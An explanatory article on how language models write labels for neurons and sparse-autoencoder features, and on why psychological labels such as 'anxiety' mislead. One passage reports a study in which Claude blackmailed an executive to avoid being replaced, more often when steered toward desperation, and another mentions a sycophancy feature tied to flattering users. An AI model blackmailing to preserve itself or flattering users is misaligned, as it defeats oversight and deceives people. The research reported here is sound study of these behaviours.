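# Psychological words in the labels that language models write for neurons and features

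## What a feature label is and what a psychological label can mean

A feature label is a short description of what one internal part of a language model responds to. Another language model usually writes the label after reading passages on which that part was active. Many labels are mundane, such as "legal clauses" or "references to the 1980s". Others use psychological words such as "deception", "anxiety" or "uncertainty". Such a label can lead readers to think that the model is deceiving someone or is anxious, although the passages behind it may have had little more in common than the word "worried".

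### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and the model uses the last layer's list to work out how probable each possible next token is. A neuron is one hidden unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, and it has one activation value per token. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as firing when that value is positive.

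Neurons are hard to describe because a single neuron often fires on things that seem unrelated. The standard explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. It spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to undo this mixing. An SAE is a second network. It takes the subject model's activations at one token, a vector x, turns them into a much longer vector a, and then rebuilds x from a:

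a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ removes negative values, and training pushes the SAE to rebuild x accurately while leaving almost every entry of a at zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the subject model's activation space, called a feature, and the matching entry of a is its activation. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) reports that the largest SAE Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting.

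Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require its features to mean anything. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, compares features to strips of printed words. If every English word were printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet were cut into ten columns, many columns would be duplicates and a modest set of them could rebuild many words, yet no column would carry part of any word's meaning. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, defines a feature as a number inside the network and a concept as a quality that an input may or may not have. A label is a hypothesis that a given feature corresponds to a given concept.

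Interest in neurons has recently revived. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are readable without an SAE. In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model written descriptions of neurons and asked it to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was 95 percent accurate when the comparison was random text, which is an easy test because almost any description on roughly the right subject would do well. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) extended the companion study's sparsity test to 23 open models and found that larger models use a smaller share of their neurons on each token but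 a larger number of them. Whether researchers use neurons or SAE features, they still have to label them.

Models have too many neurons and features for people to label by hand. GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons, and SAEs can have millions of features. Researchers therefore use a language model, called the explainer, to write the labels. They run a large body of text through the subject model, record where each feature is active, and show the explainer the passages with the highest activations, sometimes with a few weaker ones. They then ask it what the passages have in common. A scorer can test the resulting label by using it to predict activations, which yields a simulation score, or to judge which passages (detection) or marked tokens (fuzzing) activate the feature.

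### One feature, four labels

Feldhus and Kopf describe concepts ranging from the lexical (words starting with "anti-") and syntactic (direct objects) to broad categories of meaning, or topics, such as legal terminology. Psychological labels name a mental state, motive, emotion, trait or mental activity.

Imagine a feature whose strongest passages all resemble "She was worried about the exam", with the activation on "worried". An explainer could reasonably call it "the word 'worried'" (lexical), "adjectives after a form of 'be'" (syntactic), "exams and medical tests" (topical) or "anxiety" (psychological). All four fit the passages. They differ in what they predict elsewhere:

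| Passage | "the word 'worried'" | "adjectives after a form of 'be'" | "exams and medical tests" | "anxiety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was worried about the exam. | active | active | active | active |
| The dog worried the sheep. | active | – | – | – |
| The fence was green. | – | active | – | – |
| The exam starts at nine. | – | – | active | – |
| He checked the lock a fifth time and lay awake. | – | – | – | active |

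Only passages like the lower four can distinguish between the labels, and the feature's top passages may include none like them. A close negative is a passage that resembles the activating ones but does not activate the feature. "The dog worried the sheep" would be one if the feature stayed inactive on it.

Real labels are loose in the same way. Grindrod checked which features of a small one-layer model were active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*. One had the human label "grow"/"grown", and another responded to words ending in "-ing". The explainer had labeled a third as firing on words for physical actions and states involving force or effort. Grindrod reread the passages, found phrases like "his knees flexed" and "eyes fluttered shut", and concluded that the feature responds to verbs that take a body part as an argument. Fluttering eyelids involve very little effort. The explainer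 had described a grammatical pattern as a kind of experience, or something close to it.

Grindrod also drew 25 labels at random from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Two mention emotions: "references to familial relationships and the emotions tied to them" and "expressions of strong emotions and pleas for help or boundaries". The sample is far too small to estimate how common such labels are, and the labels alone are not enough to tell whether a list of words would have described the features just as well.

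### Four things "anxiety" could mean

Suppose the explainer settles on "anxiety". A reader could take this to mean any of the following:

- The text mentions anxiety.
- A speaker or character in the text is anxious.
- The feature makes the subject model write anxious words.
- The subject model is itself in a state that works like anxiety.

A researcher can test whether a feature tracks mentions of anxiety by comparing its activations on passages that mention anxiety and passages that don't. An encyclopedia entry on phobias counts as a mention, even though it doesn't describe anyone feeling anxious.

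To show that the feature tracks an anxious person, the researcher needs passages that contain either the anxious words or the feeling, but not both. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built some for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations over those stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave one direction per emotion, called an emotion vector. Unlike an SAE feature labeled by an explainer, an emotion vector had its name before anyone saw where it was active.

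They then measured the vectors on prompts that never name the emotion, such as one from a user with no job, no savings and an eviction notice. The matching vectors were generally high. In another test, the user reports taking Tylenol and only the dose changes. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was higher at 8,000 milligrams than at 1,000. In early layers, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion gave similar activations at the emotion word, but in late layers the activation for the negated version fell to nearly zero. A lexical label would not predict any of these differences.

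The Tylenol test also shows how easily a label like "a speaker is anxious" can be wrong. The user in that prompt feels great and says so. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the rise in "terrified" as the model's assessment of the situation, so "the speaker is terrified" would be wrong too. In dialogues, they found nearly perpendicular directions for the current speaker's emotion and for the other party's, and neither direction was specific to the human or the AI assistant.

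Passages that activate a feature show what the subject model was reading, so they can provide evidence about both of these readings if they are varied enough. They don't directly show how the feature affects the model's writing, because the explainer would see the same passages if the feature had no effect on the output. They can provide indirect evidence of an effect. If the text regularly turns anxious just after the feature becomes active, the feature may be helping to predict anxious words. Some pipelines, including the one behind Grindrod's *Moby-Dick* labels, also show the explainer which next tokens a feature makes likelier, but this additional evidence has to be collected deliberately.

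The direct test is steering, which means raising the feature's activation while the model writes and checking whether the text becomes more anxious. Even a clear increase would leave open whether the model itself is anxious, since a novelist can write anxious dialogue while calm.

For evidence that the model is in a state that works like anxiety, Sofroniew and colleagues look at behaviour beyond word choice. They placed the model in a simulated company where it could blackmail an executive who was about to have it replaced, and without steering it did so in 22 percent of runs. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the rate as 72 percent with steering toward "desperate" and away from "calm", and as zero with the steering reversed. Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns functional emotions and stress that they do not imply felt experience.

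They also looked for a lasting emotional state and did not find one. They trained a classifier to read a speaker's emotion from the activations, whether or not the speaker showed it. Its accuracy was between 39 and 83 percent, depending on the scenario, compared with about 7 percent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and the researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of its training data. The accuracy figures alone were therefore weak support for a psychological label.

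Goldenberg and Gross, who are psychologists, think that even the steering results fall short. Fear in a person narrows attention and speeds up decisions for a sustained period. They would want to see a comparable, sustained reorganisation of processing in the model, and until then they describe the vectors as representations of emotion concepts. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the same distinction. Much of the disagreement is over how much similarity "works like" requires. Goldenberg and Gross also object that human emotions have no consistent neural signature, so a consistent "fear" vector looks more like learned word meaning. This objection seems weaker, since averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single direction however much the individual cases vary. Researchers could test their demand about attention. A transformer's attention weights depend on its activations,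 so someone could measure whether steering with "desperate" narrows them. Goldenberg and Gross report no such measurement and argue from the fixed structure of the computation.

### Concepts, dispositions and attitudes

Some psychological words name something other than a concept. Chalmers discusses a feature that Anthropic's researchers named "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters its user. Sycophancy looks more like a disposition or character trait than a concept, since a person can be sycophantic without thinking of sycophancy or even having the concept. Chalmers allows that the concept might be active too, perhaps because the model has the explicit goal of being sycophantic, but the published results don't show whether it is.

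The suggestion is to use "feature" neutrally. Some features may correspond to properties of the system (sycophancy), many to concepts (Rwanda, the Golden Gate Bridge), and some to whole propositions (that a piece of code is unsafe). Others could correspond to attitudes, such as the model's uncertainty. In philosophy, an attitude is a stance toward a proposition, such as believing or fearing that it will rain, or wanting it to. Chalmers wants interpretability to recover attitudes together with their propositions, because concepts alone leave too much out. For example, if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing the instruction to kill humans or the instruction not to.

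Anxiety is usually about something, for example that an exam will go badly. The feature label "anxiety" leaves out what the anxiety is about and whether the model holds the attitude, ascribes it to a character or is merely processing the word. Chalmers considers it possible that SAE features encode attitudes, but finds no clear evidence in the published work that they do.

Philosophers have two main answers to what determines the content of a mental state, and Chalmers applies both to networks. On the first, a unit represents whatever reliably activates it. On the second, it represents whatever its effects are directed at, so a unit represents cats if amplifying it makes the system talk about cats or seek them out. Many theories now use both. Labels based only on the passages that activate a unit rely on the first answer.

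### Input features and output features

The two answers can differ for a single feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates input features, which mainly capture patterns in what the model reads, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes. The paper scores features on both roles using the logit lens, which projects a feature's direction onto the vocabulary, to list the 20 tokens the feature most promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how far the listed tokens rise in the model's predictions when the model is given a neutral opening ("In my experience,") and the feature is strongly amplified.

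One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2 responds to forms of the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is practically zero. Moderate steering had no useful effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount made the model write fluent sentences about a girl's messy hair, although "hair" was not among the tokens that activated the feature most.

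Of 6,800 features sampled from two sizes of Gemma-2, few scored high on both measures. Input features dominated the first half of the layers and output features dominated the last third, while features in the layers between tended to score low on both measures. Both scores count matching tokens, so a feature for something as abstract as a mood could easily score low on both.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well labels describe a feature's effect on a model's output. One feature in the paper is active on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it brings out the concept of war. Only both facts together suggest its role, which is to promote "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers steered a model with the labelled feature and with two random ones, then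 asked a judge model which of the three sets of text fitted the label. For one group of Gemma-2 features, the judge chose the right set 49 percent of the time when labels were written from activating passages, and 57 percent when they were written from the tokens the features promote. Guessing would give 33 percent.

The order reversed on inputs, where labels from activating passages generally did better. But the input test was lenient. A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. The labels "anxiety" and "the word 'worried'" would probably both pass for the invented feature above, since most sentences a model writes about anxiety will contain a word like "worried".

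A label written from the inputs that activate a neuron or feature can miss its effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the token "John" to the output both when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. The neuron's automated label, which was written from the inputs that activate it, does not include the name. Similarly, a feature with a label about deadlines could push a model toward anxious words, and a feature labeled "anxiety" could have no such effect. Steering does not fully solve this problem, because its effects vary with the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering sometimes moved the output in the opposite direction from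 the one intended.

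## GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2

Large-scale labeling of one language model by another began in May 2023 with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which a team at OpenAI published a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. The team used GPT-4 both as the explainer, which wrote the labels, and as the scorer, which tested them. Many later pipelines, including some for SAE features, follow the same steps.

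### How GPT-4 wrote the labels

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts of GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest single activation. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of university class notes, instead gives the figures as 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.

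GPT-4 received the excerpts as a column of tokens, each followed by the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. If the "worried" feature imagined earlier were a neuron, one column would read She 0, was 0, worried 10, about 0, the 0, exam 0. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) reprints the prompt, which then repeats the list but leaves out the tokens with an activation of 0. The prompt ends with an unfinished sentence for GPT-4 to complete, "the main thing the neuron does is to find".

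The prompt's instruction "Don't list examples of words" matters a good deal for psychological labels. If "worried" is the only active token, the obvious description is that word, and the instruction discourages GPT-4 from giving it. The sample answers in the prompt, however, steer GPT-4 away from psychological labels. In one sample, the active tokens are "warm" (2) and "affecting" (6), and the answer given is "present tense verbs ending in 'ing'". Going by that fragment alone, "emotional warmth" would have been the better label, since it covers "warm" too. Labeling the same neurons with and without the instruction would show how much it matters.

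GPT-4 nevertheless wrote lexical labels. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, quote one that reads "the word 'most' and words related to comparison". They also found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 percent of the labels, and they object that its scope is unclear. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only mozzarella. A label like "words related to anxiety" would be similarly unclear. It could mean a short list of words or any language that conveys the feeling, so a reader who wants a psychological label could interpret it as one.

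### The simulation score

To test a label, the OpenAI team gave it to GPT-4 in a fresh call, together with excerpts with the activations removed. GPT-4 then predicted an activation from 0 to 10 for each token. Each prediction was an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that GPT-4 gave to each number. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) prints a later prompt in the same style. Its sample label is about vowels, and the sample answer gives 10 to "a" and "e" and 0 to the consonants.

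The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions s and the real activations a, taken over all tokens t:

r = Σ(s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √[Σ(s_t − s̄)² · Σ(a_t − ā)²]

Here s̄ and ā are the averages of s and a. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and a score near 0 means that they have almost no linear relationship. The predictions don't have to match the activations in size, so predicting 5 wherever the real value is 10, and 0 wherever it is 0, still gives a score of 1.

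These are predictions a scorer might make for the "worried" neuron from the four labels discussed earlier:

| | She | was | worried | about | the | exam | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| "the word 'worried'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "adjectives after a form of 'be'" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| "anxiety" | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0.80 |
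| "exams and medical tests" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | −0.20 |

The score easily rules out the label about exams, but "anxiety" still gets about 0.80, even though the scorer assigns a 6 to "exam" because exams make people anxious. If the scorer had assigned activation only to "worried", the "anxiety" label would have scored 1.

More text helps against some wrong labels. OpenAI scored each label on ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Adjectives after "is" or "was" are common in English, so random text would probably expose the syntactic label. Passages that convey anxiety without the word "worried" are rarer. Huang and colleagues work out the odds for a similar case, a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". If a share p of all excerpts contains the revealing text, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts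 contains it is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p for small p.

If one excerpt in 200 conveys anxiety without using "worried", the random excerpts would reveal the error about 2.5 percent of the time.

Random excerpts that don't expose the errors of the label "anxiety" can raise its score. Suppose five excerpts have the activations and predictions in the table, and each is padded to 64 tokens with zeros. Adding five random excerpts on which the neuron is silent and the scorer predicts 0 throughout raises the score from 0.80 to 0.83, because the scorer is right about hundreds more silent tokens. Two of the random excerpts are then replaced with harder ones. In "The dog worried the sheep", the neuron is at 10 and the scorer predicts 0. In "He checked the lock a fifth time and lay awake", the neuron is silent and the scorer predicts 8 on "awake". The score falls to 0.72, but a researcher who saw only that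 number would still think the label was good.

Bills and colleagues also made a comparison that is more useful here. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the team built a lookup table of the neuron's average activation on each token and used it to predict activations. The table ignores context. If a psychological label scores no higher than the table, the score gives no reason to prefer the label to a list of words. Dan Mossing, a member of the team, used such comparisons to find neurons that a word list could not explain, including some that respond to similes.

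### Most of the labels scored poorly

In its announcement, OpenAI reported more than 1,000 labels with a score of at least 0.8, which means that, according to GPT-4, the label accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700, or only 0.6 percent of the neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. OpenAI said that the "vast majority" of labels scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply as the model being explained got larger. Larger explainer models did better, but people still wrote better labels than GPT-4.

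"Language models can explain neurons in language models" lists several limits of the method. Some neurons might respond to many concepts, or to one that people have no word for. A label based on input text also leaves out the neuron's effect on later computation. For example, a neuron that is active on periods could be making a capital letter more likely or counting sentences. And since a label describes only a correlation, even a high-scoring one might fail on unfamiliar text. According to the paper's list of contributions, Leo Gao "first noticed explanations were overly broad". The label "anxiety" would be too broad in this way for a neuron that responds only to the word "worried".

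OpenAI partly addressed this problem by having GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples and then revise the label based on the neuron's activations on them, which raised scores. For the "worried" neuron, GPT-4 might narrow the label because the neuron does not activate on the passage about the man checking his lock, but only if it had generated that passage as a counterexample.

The team also labeled directions in the model's activation space instead of single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the scorer's predictions, and repeated. In layer 10 the average score was 0.147 for neurons and 0.718 for these directions. The two scores are hard to compare, because the procedure adjusts each direction to fit its label. If GPT-4 labeled a direction "anxiety" in an early round, later rounds would move it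 toward the scorer's predictions for that label. The direction might then detect anxious text well, but its label would partly reflect how GPT-4 applies the word.

Correlation was itself a substitute for a more expensive test, the ablation score. The researchers replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 was running and measured how far its predictions for the next token moved. They then compared this with the shift caused by holding the neuron at its average value:

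ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with average activation)

A score of 1 means the model predicts the same tokens with the simulated neuron as with the real one. A score of 0 means the simulation does no better than a constant. Bills and colleagues found the correlation to be a reasonable substitute for this ablation score and mostly used the correlation. The ablation score has the same limitation if the researchers compute it on the same excerpts. On the sentence about the exam, a neuron simulated from "anxiety" would still have an activation of 9 where the real one has 10.

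Labels can also look much better to people than their scores would suggest. Lee and colleagues reran the method on neurons whose original score was above 0.35. The labels that GPT-4 wrote for these neurons with the original prompt had an average score of 0.23. Five of the paper's authors rated labels for a sample of such neurons, comparing each label with a display of the neuron's activations, and gave an average rating of 4.37 out of 5. Some of the gap is probably due to the scorer, since Lee and colleagues had to use a weaker model than GPT-4. But raters who look at activating passages can easily see that a label fits those passages and have little chance to notice what else it would cover, so they could rate a psychological label very highly.

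Their main experiment tested the format of the prompt. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, showing it ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.21 and cut the prompt's length by more than half. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the format made no significant difference to the score.

### Testing the labels that scored best

Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 labels from those that scored at least 0.8. In their test of whether a label predicts activations, which they call the observational mode, they read each label as a claim that the neuron is active on every string the label covers and on no others. For example, the label "years between 2000 and 2003" means that the neuron is active on "2001" and inactive on "pizza".

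To check the first half of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases covered by the label and write a sentence around each. To check the second half, they searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They also inspected the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent valid.

The neurons were active on 64 percent of the strings that their labels covered (the precision), and the labels covered 50 percent of the strings on which the neurons were active (the recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real labels carry information. However, the test included only GPT-4's best labels, and among these a higher simulation score did not go with a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1).

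This test is considerably stricter about the label "anxiety" than the simulation score is. GPT-3.5 might list "nervous", "dread", "panic", "worried" and 16 other terms. A neuron that responds only to "worried" would be active on one of the 20, so the label's precision would be 0.05, which would show that it is too broad, although its simulation score in the example above was 0.83. But GPT-3.5 listed examples of only one or two words each, so the test can't show whether a neuron responds to anxiety or only to words for it. A neuron that responds to 20 different anxiety words would pass even if it did not respond to an anxious scene that used none of them.

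Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a precision of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for all other labels. This is the study's closest comparison of lexical labels with others. It does not show that GPT-4 is biased towards meaning over form, because the labels belong to different neurons, and the neurons with form-based labels may have been easier to describe.

GPT-4 labeled one neuron "days of the week". The neuron was inactive on days that did not follow the word "on", and active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they did. A label about what follows "on" would have described it better than the topic GPT-4 named. GPT-4 labeled another neuron "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues tested it with pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as signing a peace treaty as a "trivial" or a "momentous" event in history. The neuron was about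 as active on the large changes as on the small ones. Among 100 labels whose neurons were also active on something outside the label, they found at least six where the error involved opposites.

Emotion labels are particularly at risk of naming one emotion when the neuron also responds to its opposite. "Calm" and "anxious" appear in similar sentences, and a neuron that responds to both would be better labeled "words for how tense someone is". If all its top passages happened to contain "anxious", neither the explainer nor a scorer using random excerpts would be likely to detect the response to "calm". Huang and colleagues did not report a case with emotions, but their method of swapping one adjective would be an easy way to look for one.

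Most of the stray activations, however, had no clear connection with the label but still formed coherent groups, as one would expect if single neurons represent several concepts. The test may also be stricter than OpenAI's claim about the labels, because it counts any activation above zero, whereas GPT-4 wrote the labels from the strongest activations. Some of the low recall may therefore come from weak activations that nobody had tried to describe. This explanation works less well for low precision, because a neuron that is not active at all on "Thursday" can hardly be a neuron for days of the week.

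### Swapping neurons' values

The second test, called intervention mode, checks whether GPT-2 uses the neurons as their labels suggest. Suppose a neuron's label is "years". The researchers give the model "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. Then they give it "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one, and let the model continue. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

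They ran versions of this test for numbers, verbs, locations, names of people, time expressions and plural endings, with two tasks for each and 256 pairs of prompts per task. None of these groups was psychological, and together they covered about 27 percent of all the labels. GPT-2 XL could already do every task without interference. Since one neuron might have little effect alone, the researchers swapped sets of neurons, ranging from the top 1 percent to all of them. They chose the sets by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept, by how closely the neurons' activations followed the relevant tokens, or at random.

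Neurons chosen by label did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except on numbers, where they did better than chance but much worse than neurons chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons whose activations best matched the target accounted for 80 percent of the effect. The team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer.

The comparison with activation-based selection is somewhat unfair to the labels, because that method ranked neurons by their behaviour on the test's own inputs. Random selection did not have this advantage, yet someone who wanted to edit how GPT-2 handles locations would have done as well by picking neurons at random as by reading their labels. Huang and colleagues suspect that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis and that English is too vague for labelling them. They suggest that a restricted form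 of English, or a programming language, might work better, and other researchers have since pursued this idea.

### Neuron labels since 2023

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, rebuilt the method in 2024 for the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at a cost of about five cents per neuron. Their explainer read ordinary text with markers around the active tokens and wrote 25 candidate labels, and the pipeline kept the one with the highest simulation score. On 100 neurons, these labels averaged 0.61, while labels from a human expert, who could revise them after seeing the score, averaged 0.55. The team had trained the scorer used for these figures on machine-written labels. With an ordinary Llama model as the scorer, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34.

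In one example, a lexical label correctly received a higher simulation score than a conceptual one. A neuron in the last layer was active on pieces of words such as "OBTAIN", "NOTABUG" and "stabilito", the Italian for "established". Of five candidate labels, "mentions of stability, reliability, or questions about the quality of something" scored 0.08, while a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The scores differed so much because the passages had very little in common besides spelling. The word "worried" and the concept of anxiety usually occur together, so the same procedure could easily keep the wrong label for a neuron that responds to only one of them.

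The team included five random texts among the 25 used for scoring to penalise overly broad labels, a problem they knew about. After using the labels in practice, they concluded that a good metric should also check related contexts in which a neuron is inactive, which is the purpose of close negatives. They had found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025), Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi found that newer explainers' labels for SAE features were still too broad. *NeuronScope* (2026) proposes sorting a neuron's activating passages into groups and labeling each group separately. This should help with a neuron that responds to both exams and sheep, but not with one whose passages all contain "worried", since they would end up in a single group. Later OpenAI models have also labeled SAE features using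 the original prompts, as shown on the *oai_token-act-pair* page of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

In November 2026 Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire reported much better results for neurons. One coauthor, Nick Cammarata, had first suggested using GPT-4 to explain neurons while at OpenAI. The team used research agents that could run experiments on a neuron before describing it, instead of having a model read a few passages once. They also traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is far larger than GPT-2.

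Besides the test against random text described earlier, they ran two more demanding tests. In one, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, much as in OpenAI's ablation score. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. In the other, they used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

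These results are impressive compared with those for GPT-2, and they show that the descriptions capture something the model depends on. They are less informative about whether a feature represents a word or a feeling, because text that a model writes to sound anxious will usually contain "worried" as well. The repair test has a similar weakness wherever the word and the feeling occur together.

Choi and colleagues' automated label for the "John" neuron leaves out the neuron's effect on Llama's output. Neurons' effects on output may well be simpler than their inputs suggest. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

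Some evidence suggests that well-chosen neurons respond to more than particular words. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by their top passages, their automated labels and their contribution to the output, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons that responded only to a fixed list of words should have had little advantage over the keyword search. It is unclear how much the labels contributed to this result, because the selection also used the passages and the outputs.

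## EleutherAI's pipeline and its detection and fuzzing tests

Scoring was the expensive part of OpenAI's method, because the scorer had to predict an activation for every token. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released an open-source pipeline in which the scorer answers yes-or-no questions instead. The group estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the pipeline, now a software library called Delphi. Researchers widely use Delphi to label SAE features, and they also use its tests in other pipelines.

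### From passages to a label

The pipeline first runs 10 million tokens of text through the subject model in 256-token stretches and records where each feature is active. That is too little text for some features. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 features per layer, about 15 percent of the features were never active, and another 15 percent were active at most 200 times.

For each remaining feature, the explainer (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) reads 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens, and a list after each passage gives their activations. Labeling a million features this way costs about $200. Since 32 tokens is only a sentence or two, the explainer can't detect a mood that builds over a page. Paulo and colleagues left features that depend on longer context for later work.

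Like OpenAI's prompt, the instructions discourage lists of words by telling the explainer to summarize the pattern and not to focus on examples of important tokens. They also forbid lists of possible interpretations. If every passage contains "worried" and expresses anxiety, the most accurate answer would be "the word 'worried', or possibly anxiety", but the explainer is not allowed to give it.

The sample answer in the prompt mentions feeling. It describes three passages with marked idioms, such as "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", as "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". A longer version of the prompt shows the explainer how to reason step by step. Its sample reasoning starts with common idioms, then checks for missed patterns and adds the positive sentiment. OpenAI's sample answer was grammatical and described verbs ending in "ing". The prompt alone doesn't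 show whether the sample answer affects the labels, but running the pipeline again with a purely grammatical one would be an easy way to find out.

The choice of passages affects both the label and its scores. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from a feature's strongest passages with labels written from its whole range of activations. For one feature, the strongest passages led the explainer to the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Much of what the feature responded to shared letters with "buffer" but not its meaning, and the wider sample led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". This wider label scored 95 percent on fuzzing and 93 percent on detection, compared with 80 and 74 percent for the label about the concept.

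A label like "anxiety" could arise in the same way. Suppose a feature is active on every "worried", but most strongly in tense scenes. An explainer shown only those scenes would have no example like "the dog worried the sheep", where the word means "harassed", as evidence against a psychological label.

The wider sample can also lead to a poor label, although labels from it scored higher on average. For a feature about food, the label from the wider sample was a vague one about words near prepositions and articles, and it scored 54 percent on detection. The label from the strongest passages described food and leftovers and scored 89 percent.

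### Detection, fuzzing and their cost

In detection, the scorer receives the label and five passages, and outputs 1 for each passage where it predicts the feature is active and 0 for the others. The main experiments tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 that did not.

In fuzzing, the scorer receives passages with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the label. For the "worried" feature, a correct example would be "She was worried about the exam" with "worried" marked. EleutherAI's first version made incorrect examples by moving the marks to random inactive tokens, such as "about". In the version on Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* page, the incorrect examples are passages on which the feature is inactive, with random tokens marked.

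The page gives the score as

score = ½ (TP/P + TN/N)

where P is the number of activating passages, TP is how many of those the scorer accepts, N is the number of non-activating ones, and TN is how many of those it rejects. EleutherAI used the same kind of balanced average for detection. Guessing gives 50 percent.

Typical labels do much better than guessing but are far from perfect. With the standard prompt, Paulo and colleagues report median scores of 76 percent on fuzzing and 74 percent on detection. Labels assigned at random scored 51 percent on both tests, and labels for an SAE with random weights scored 55 percent on fuzzing and 54 percent on detection.

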